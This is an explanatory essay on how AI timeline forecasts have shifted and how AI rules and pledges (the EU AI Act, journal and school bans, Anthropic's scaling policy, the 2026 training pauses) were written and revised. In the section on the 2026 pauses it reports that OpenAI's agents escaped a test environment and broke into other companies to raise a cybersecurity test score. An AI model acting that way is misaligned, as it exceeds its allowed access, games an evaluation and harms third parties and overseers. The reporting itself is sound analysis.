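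In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the AI Impacts survey, which asked 2,778 researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so respondents must have been reacting to the wording, perhaps because "occupation" made them think of particular people and workplaces. The date for tasks had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, a little over a year earlier and before ChatGPT came out. That 13-year shift is large, but much smaller than the 69-year difference between the two questions.

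The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published its dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's dates in the table assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Half of that 80% falls before 2050, so the forecast amounts to roughly a 40% chance by then.

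On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, a "weakly general" system must do well on a few language and mathematics tests and learn an old video game. For the later date, one system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. An LLM that could do any office job but could not control the robot would fail that test. Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) reports that the site's median forecast for the first general system was about 50 years away in 2020, but had moved to 2031 by the end of 2024. The date forecast in July 2026 is therefore about a year later than the one forecast in 2024, although models had improved a great deal in between.

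All these forecasts predate METR's November report on Anthropic, so they do not show how the wider public of experts reacted to it.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often and more openly than the others. It defines its milestones by what a company would choose. An "automated coder" exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. People could still be useful under both definitions, since people and AI together might do better than either alone.

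| Forecast published | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the single most likely year, medians later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo); about 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described an AI takeoff month by month. Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would come in 2027, and in November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year, with medians "somewhat longer". When a forecast has a long tail of later years, its median falls well after its most likely year. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance and every later year less, and still have a median of 2030.

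One author, Eli Lifland, had already postponed his forecast dates in May 2025, a month after publication, after feedback led him to correct his model, according to AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made a larger change in December, putting the median for full coding automation three to five years later than in April. It attributed the change mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, instead emphasised limits on electricity, data centres and chips, and gave the model's date for superintelligence as July 2034. The forecasters know their own model best, so their explanation is more reliable. Either way, the dates moved because the forecasting method changed, in a year when AI models improved quickly.

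In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the group reported only slightly shorter timelines and was "somewhat more confident" in them because its model and evidence had improved. Its biggest shift towards earlier dates came less than three months later.

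A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty. The group replied that on average it should, but that the uncertainty could easily grow if progress looked slow, because the remaining probability would then spread over many distant years. For example, a forecast might give a 50% chance to 2028 and a 50% chance to some year between 2035 and 2055. If 2028 passes without the event, the forecaster can rule out that year but must now spread all the probability over a 20-year range.

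Other forecasters working from similar evidence arrived at different dates. In spring 2026, Todd expected AGI in three to four years if existing trends continued, and in one to two if progress was accelerating. A simpler model by Kwa, which METR published in February, predicted that AI research would be 99% automated in about 2032.

### Forecasts after METR's November report

Five days after METR reported that AI had helped roughly double Anthropic's pace, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development considerably. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

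They reached the date for the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
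| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of the five methods use Anthropic's data or METR's reading of those data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate methods would usually provide. An error in the data or in METR's reading would move several dates at once. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3.

The earliest date also depends on a small share of the runs of the forecasters' own model. In August, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, so keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate discards more than 96% of them. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the speed-up grows more slowly in those runs than in the typical run that matches November alone.

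When an observation is this unlikely under a model, the model, the observation, or both could be wrong. Suppose a reader trusted the August model and gave a speed-up of that size a 4% chance. Suppose also that METR would report such a speed-up half the time if it were real and a tenth of the time if it were not. After seeing METR's report, the reader should raise the 4% to about 17%. A reader who trusted the model less should go much higher. Lifland and colleagues decided that their model was wrong and looked for the cause, but reached no strong conclusion.

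Others moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if none existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also thinks many forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier. He points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If the companies' statements were credible, outside confirmation should not have moved anyone's dates by three years. But forecasters had reason to discount claims from companies that profit from seeming to be ahead, and METR had seen non-public evidence.

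Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of organisations whose warnings about the near future grew much more urgent within weeks. It quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, on a "reasonable chance" that within six months there will be a disaster with very many deaths or the overthrow of the government. Most people in the same community still think such dangers are years away. Many of them also read the same redacted report, so similar revisions to their forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be.

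### How *AI 2027* has scored

*AI 2027* made enough dated, numerical predictions for people to check its accuracy. At the end of September 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted would happen by August had happened, about a month late. Five months of predicted progress therefore took about six months, or roughly 83% of the predicted speed. These were also the easiest predictions, since they covered only the first few months.

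The AI Futures Project later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It has since revised the figure to about 75%. These percentages measure speed, not the share of predictions that came true. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028. At 75%, it would take 31 months, until about the end of October 2027.

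The 65% average also combines measures with very different results. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point, while the leading companies' revenue was at 80%. The average came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI does in practice. Revenue later passed the scenario's prediction, according to a reply to the blog.

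The research speed-up has shifted even more relative to the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is now accelerating progress by an amount the scenario predicted for five months later. Going from 17% of the prediction to five months ahead of it within a year would take extremely fast growth. Part of the change may come from measurement, because the forecasters made the early estimate themselves and the later one rests on internal data from a single company.

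The scenario was far too optimistic about the length of tasks that agents complete in real work. Naam estimates that it overstated that length by a factor of more than 100, compared with records from inside OpenAI and Google. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months, and much longer at the slower rate that Naam finds in OpenAI's records. His comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, who had measured tasks by METR's standard and acknowledged that real work might differ a great deal.

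### Where experts expected too little

Forecasts of test scores have usually been wrong in the other direction. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The study *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to forecast the length of the tasks models could do without writing out their working. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a newer model on the same tasks.

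| Forecast made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| 2022 | 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | Tasks of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by 2030 | Probably 15–40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 |

The last result is a rough estimate because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The plausible range is eight minutes to an hour, and even eight minutes would exceed the forecast for 2028.

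People who follow the field closely have made the same mistake. Cotra published predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and by the next month she found the ones about software engineering "much too conservative", as she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes surprise at Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, and then again at Opus 4.6. An unbiased forecaster should be surprised about equally often in both directions. One unexpectedly strong model can be chance, but several in a row suggest that the forecasts are too slow.

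The Forecasting Research Institute drew this conclusion about its own panel in 2026. It thinks the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to expect higher test scores than the experts do, but not to assume that their date of 2050 for AGI is too late by the same margin. The experts may be underestimating scores but still be right to expect a long delay between high scores and AI that can do every professional's job. Forecasters can check predictions about scores within a year or two, but the predictions that matter most take much longer to check.

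Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* shows how hard it is to judge a long forecast. She estimated how much computing power AGI might need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers could afford it. Her median date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting that growth in computing power would drive the field, but considers its date about twenty years too late. Underestimating growth rates can make a forecast years too late. If AGI needed ten billion times the effective compute of the models of the time, reaching that level would take nearly 17 years at 4-fold annual growth, but less than nine at 14-fold.

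But AGI by her definition has not arrived, so the critics are comparing her date with newer forecasts rather than with an outcome. The experts' median of 2050 is still close to hers.

Anthropic's forecast will be easier to check. In 2025, the company predicted that "powerful AI", which its chief executive describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, would probably emerge by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned the forecast into a testable claim, asked for intermediate predictions, and judged it unlikely to come true.

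## Rules written and rewritten since 2020

New York City's schools lifted their ban on ChatGPT after four and a half months, and the journal *Science* dropped its ban on AI-written text after just under ten. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, and withdrew the promise in 2026. Better models directly caused few of these changes. More often, a rule had become too burdensome to keep, or people were already using the tools it banned. Rules that hold a particular person responsible for a piece of work have lasted longer, but they are also less burdensome.

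### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 11 months after GPT-3 came out. The draft classified AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, had to state each system's intended purpose and control the risks of using it that way. An LLM has no single intended purpose, and the draft had no rules for general-purpose models.

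The member states began to address this gap in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's launch, by drafting provisions on general-purpose AI. They adopted their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for the developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, partly to protect their start-ups, but negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023. Popularity explains the timing of the change better than capability does, because a model that could do many tasks already existed when the Commission wrote its draft, and by 2023 millions of voters were using one.

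Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Developers can calculate a model's training compute before training, but they can't run benchmarks until the model exists.

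GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At the time of the agreement, the Commission expected the threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025, two months before the duties began, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above the threshold. If the largest training runs grew 5-fold a year from GPT-4's release, they were almost 100 times the threshold when the duties began.

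The threshold can also miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, but the model outperformed the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, while better training methods let strong ones stay below it. The lawmakers anticipated this, so the Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can classify a model below it as a systemic risk.

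In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, and the postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules would have applied. The new dates come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026):

| Duties | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and exam marking | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
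| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Politics and money also mattered. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission was trying to cut regulation across the economy to make Europe more competitive. None of these reasons depended on what the models could do. The same law tightened other rules by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

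### A school ban and a journal ban

In early January 2023, New York City's education department confirmed that it had blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks, citing harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the answers. On 18 May the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the ban. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the tool's potential and the fact that students would need to understand it in their working lives.

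The case is better evidence of how quickly an institution can reverse a hasty decision than of how quickly models improved. GPT-4 came out between the two decisions, but Banks' argument would have been just as good in January. The ban was also hard to enforce, because students could open ChatGPT on a phone or at home. It mainly affected students who had no other device and teachers who wanted to show a class how the tool worked.

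On 26 January 2023, *Science* editor-in-chief Holden Thorp announced that authors could not use text, figures or images from ChatGPT or similar tools, and that breaking the rule would count as scientific misconduct. On 16 November the journal began to allow AI-assisted text if authors disclosed which tool they had used and how. Editors still had to approve AI-generated images. *Nature* had allowed AI-assisted text with disclosure since it set its policy in January 2023.

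The two journals chose different rules for the same models. Editors cannot reliably recognise AI-written text, so a ban depends on authors being honest. A disclosure rule does too, but it gives an honest author no reason to hide that he used ChatGPT to correct his English.

### ICML turns to its reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, prohibited papers containing LLM-generated text from its 2023 meeting, except where the text was part of an experiment. After complaints, the organisers explained that authors could still use a model to polish their own writing. They called the policy a cautious response to unsettled questions about plagiarism and ownership, and they expected to revise it. Later conferences let authors use generative AI but held them responsible for everything in the paper.

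By 2026 the debate had moved to peer reviewers. After surveying its community, ICML offered two policies on using LLMs in reviewing. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, Policy A bans LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B allows reviewers to use a model to help them understand a paper or polish a review, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for its authors or write the review.

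Authors can insist on Policy A, under which their paper's reviews must be written without AI, and reviewers declare which policy they want to follow. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* says that anyone whose own paper requires Policy A must also be willing to review under it. Because the conference offered a choice of policies, it did not have to settle its members' disagreement about using AI in reviews.

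Some reviewers broke the rules anyway. In March 2026 the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, without full review because people required to review in return for submitting them had used LLMs after agreeing not to. Shah, Gorman and Kamath (2026) defended the penalty in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* as necessary to protect trust in reviewing. The 2% includes only papers linked to violations that the organisers detected, so it doesn't measure how many reviewers broke the rules. Many of the reviewers who were caught presumably understood the technology better than almost anyone, yet agreeing to a workable rule did not ensure that they followed it.

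### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, tying safety measures to what its models could do. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft before going further. Each set of measures was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If the measures weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

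In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 text. The company had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF but had not included it in its main list of revisions.

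Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause and moved several demanding measures, including protection against theft by foreign states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, the American government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its top level of security as "currently not possible".

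This account involves capability, politics and money. Capability contributed because the models outgrew the tests that were supposed to trigger the rule. Competition was probably the main reason for dropping the promise to pause. A company can install filters against misuse without losing its place in the market, but a pause lets its rivals move ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also gave competition as the reason, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

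People disagree about how binding the promise ever was. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions made an exception for cases where rivals did not take similar precautions. Williams and Freund trace this exception to a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

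But Karnofsky also accepts that the policy gave people the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A critic quoted in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and encouraged him to hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. The footnote is a reasonable defence against the charge that Anthropic violated its policy, but a weak answer to people who relied on what its staff told them.

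Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy at first but came to prefer it. Under the old policy, Anthropic could be forced to pause if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, which gave it a reason not to. Under the new policy, it publishes a report on its overall risk every three to six months, including risks from some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added openness, and that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work.

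Version 3.0 also removed the lower threshold for automated research. That threshold covered models that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and crossing it required a written case that the risks were acceptable. The remaining threshold is the point at which AI makes progress about twice as fast. The debate that followed METR's November report on Anthropic was therefore about this threshold, whose definition Anthropic had already reworded in April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, though the April changes, at least, were small.

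### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI made an unplanned pause in training five months after Anthropic dropped its pledge. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to stop training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that by mid-August the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

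OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, but still released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Because releases lag behind training, the pause may affect products only later, if at all.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January at the earliest and had paused the general release of new frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented these steps as a voluntary start on rules that he wants lawmakers to adopt. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, which the company used to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to work such as security and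 alignment, after moving dozens earlier, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

Anthropic paused nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so. The old promise would have applied when a model crossed a defined threshold, whether or not the company wanted to stop. Anthropic chose when to begin the 2026 delay and will end it when satisfied. Version 3.0 leaves room for stronger measures if the company has a clear lead, and in November Anthropic's newest model held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is hard to tell from one delay what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

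Investors, at least, did not react badly to the decision, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. Many things move a newly listed share, and one day's trading cannot show what a six-week delay will cost, but the rise is some evidence against the argument that a company cannot afford to slow down at all.

### Who can afford to stop first

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. It urged the American government to support an international system that could slow development, and it argued that competition prevents any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The payoffs below, for one of two laboratories, are invented to illustrate it:

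| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory continues | 1 | 4 |
| Laboratory pauses | 0 | 3 |

The laboratory gains a point by continuing, whatever the rival does. If both reason this way, each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. Both continuing is an equilibrium, and one side's promise to pause does not change that.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, rejects the comparison. He thinks the situation is dangerous enough that stopping makes sense even if only one laboratory does it, and that each laboratory that stops makes it easier for others to follow. If continuing also exposes a laboratory to dangers from its own models worth 2 points, the top row of the table becomes −1 and 2, and pausing is better whatever the rival does. Irving and the petitioners therefore disagree mainly about the size of the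 danger, which benchmarks cannot measure. In August, Zvi did not yet agree with Irving, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to demand a pause, quoting earlier promises by all three companies. Anthropic had made its promise in 2023 and withdrawn it six months before the letter. Meta and OpenAI had each promised in 2025 to stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk and they could not make it safe. Sanders could not enforce any of these promises, though quoting even a withdrawn one can embarrass a company.

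The companies themselves propose slowing development rather than stopping it. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable because it might let authoritarian states take the lead and would delay the benefits. In September he proposed outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of development, and talks with China. His November principles for a law add risk assessments, testing and auditing, and a limit on how quickly AI may improve itself. After finishing a significantly stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next. Anthropic will first try a 14-day wait.

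A waiting period slows fast cycles far more than slow ones. Assume that each model contributes to the next only once the wait is over, and that no other work can proceed in the meantime:

| Time to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 114 days | 160 days |
| 10 days | 24 days | 70 days |
| 1 day | 15 days | 61 days |

At the top of the table, the 14-day rule lengthens the cycle by 14%, and by less in practice, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. It would make a much bigger difference if AI began to produce new models within days, which Amodei wants to prevent. The rule is therefore a small burden on Anthropic today but would become a heavy one when it was needed, as the 2023 pledge would have.

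OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. The company wants the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, starting with a test of whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for shared standards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that one of the measures OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which summarises how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

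Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it would reflect better training methods as well as more compute. But it could miss gains from reinforcement learning, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do. OpenAI would use it together with other evaluations. A limit based on perplexity alone could go out of date, much as the EU's compute threshold did.

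These were still proposals at the end of November. In its roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### When a yearly report was too slow

Governments use the International AI Safety Report when they write rules for AI, though the report itself sets none. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, leads a large group of experts who review the research on what AI can do and how dangerous it is. They published the first full edition in January 2025 and planned a new one each year, but they also issued shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025.

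Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl explained the change in an article titled "AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track", which Transformer's *A deal not worth making* lists. Of the changes described here, this one is the most clearly connected to capability. The report's writers had no product to protect and no ban to enforce, and they changed the schedule because of new evidence. They could also fix the problem easily by publishing more often, whereas a parliament cannot pass a short update to a law every few months.

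### Rules that lasted

*Science* began allowing AI-written text in November 2023 but kept the rule from its January 2023 policy that an AI program cannot be an author. *Nature* had adopted the same rule two days before *Science*. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added it in May 2023. The editors reasoned that an author must answer for a paper's accuracy and originality, which a chatbot cannot do. Progress since then has not weakened their reasoning, because a better chatbot still cannot be disciplined for fraud or asked to retract a paper.

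American copyright law also requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image that he said his AI system had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, a federal court agreed in August 2023, and an appeals court upheld that decision in March 2025. The principle is much older than LLMs. In 1884 the Supreme Court ruled that a photograph could have an author even though a camera made the picture, because the photographer had arranged the scene, the light and the pose.

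How much a person must contribute is less settled. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt does not by itself make someone the output's author, because prompts give people too little control over the output with the technology generally available at the time. If a future tool let users determine every detail by description, the Office could reach a different answer and still require a human author, as the law has since the nineteenth century.

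### Whether responsibility outlasts capability

These cases suggest that rules about who is responsible last longer than rules about what models can do or whether people may use them:

| Rule | What it settled | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's block on ChatGPT | Use | Lifted after four and a half months |
| *Science*'s ban on AI-written text | Use | Dropped after nearly ten months |
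| ICML's ban on AI-written text | Use | Dropped for later conferences |
| The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold | Capability | Over 30 models above it before the duties began |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Capability and responsibility | Dropped after 29 months |
| The EU's duties for high-risk uses | Responsibility | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| No AI authors in major journals | Responsibility | Kept when *Science* lifted its ban |
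| Reviewers answer for their reviews (ICML) | Responsibility | Applies under both 2026 policies |
| Human authorship in American copyright | Authorship | Upheld in 2023 and 2025 |

The EU's high-risk duties are the main exception. They require particular companies to control the risks of particular uses, such as hiring, and would have made as much sense for 2021 software as for 2026 software. The EU postponed them anyway because compliance was expensive and the standards were late. Anthropic's pledge is a partial exception. A capability threshold triggered it, but its purpose was to make the company responsible for its own models.

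The burden a rule imposes explains the table about as well as its subject matter does. Refusing to list ChatGPT as an author places almost no burden on a journal. A laboratory that pauses loses time to its rivals, and certifying hiring software costs its maker money. The three bans on use inconvenienced honest people and took effort to enforce. Separating the two explanations would require burdensome rules about responsibility that lasted, or easy rules about capability that failed. The EU threshold comes closest to the second kind. It was easy to write, and within two years it no longer singled out the most capable models.

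A rule can also last because it specifies little. "Authors are responsible for the whole paper" applies both to an author who wrote every word and to one who only skimmed an agent's output. As models take on longer tasks, authors who rely on agents will have more to check and be less able to check it. Journals may keep the rule for decades even as these authors understand less and less of the work.

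The sample is too small for statistics to help. If three of six rules failed at random, the chance that they would be exactly the three about use or capability is 1 in 20. That would be modest evidence if somebody had classified the rules before knowing their outcomes, but here the outcomes came first. The cases also aren't independent. Journals read each other's policies, so the refusals to accept AI authors are closer to one decision than to three. Reversals attract more attention than rules that stay in place, and a rule that has lasted three years may still fall in the fourth. A fairer test would take every AI policy that a random sample of schools, journals and companies had in force in mid-2023, classify each by its subject and cost, and then check which were still in force in 2026.

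## Why norms lag behind a fast-changing technology

People follow a norm partly because they expect others to follow it, so a norm can outlive its original reason by decades and then collapse within a few years. In a simple model, if capability doubles every four months, a norm that takes two years to adjust suits language models 64 times less capable than current ones. The assumptions behind that figure often fail, especially the assumption that the norm depends on capability. Slow adjustment also makes it hard to decide when to write a rule, because lawmakers know little about a new technology at first and have trouble changing it later.

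### What keeps a norm in place

Suppose two people want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants and don't care which. If each expects the other at Luigi's, both go there, and neither gains by going elsewhere alone. The philosopher David Lewis used coordination problems like this one in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people come to drive on the same side of the road, or to use words with the same meanings, without agreeing to.

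The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out David Lewis's definition, under which a regularity in behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also prefer that all conform if nearly all do, and the same must be true of some alternative regularity. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is a convention, and because driving on the left would have worked too, facts about cars cannot explain why a country drives on the right. Facts about LLMs may likewise fail to explain the conventions that people form around them.

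*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) distinguishes conventions from social norms. Following a convention serves a person's own interest, as when a driver keeps to the usual side of the road. A social norm usually requires something people would rather avoid, such as paying for a shared service they could use free. People comply with a social norm if they expect others to comply and also believe that others think they should and may punish them if they don't. *Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls the first expectation empirical and the second normative.

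A social norm can turn a conflict of interest into a coordination problem. In the prisoner's dilemma between two AI laboratories, each gains a point by continuing, whatever its rival does. Now suppose there is a norm of pausing, and a laboratory that continues while its rival pauses loses 2 of its 4 points because customers or staff leave. Its payoffs become:

| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
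|---|---|---|
| Laboratory continues | 1 | 2 |
| Laboratory pauses | 0 | 3 |

A laboratory now does best to pause if its rival pauses, but it still does best to continue if its rival continues. Bicchieri finds the same two equilibria for every social norm, one in which everyone follows it and one in which nobody does. With these invented payoffs, a laboratory should pause only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause too. A norm against racing could therefore fail even if every company would prefer it to succeed.

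Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, uses "norm" more broadly, for any behaviour that people want to follow when they expect others to. People may conform because they fear punishment, for example, or because a norm gives them a ready-made answer to a hard decision, such as when to retire. The American Social Security system originally encouraged people to retire at 65. In the early 1960s Congress made the expected benefits essentially the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, but retirements continued to bunch at 65 for about three decades, until well into the 1990s.

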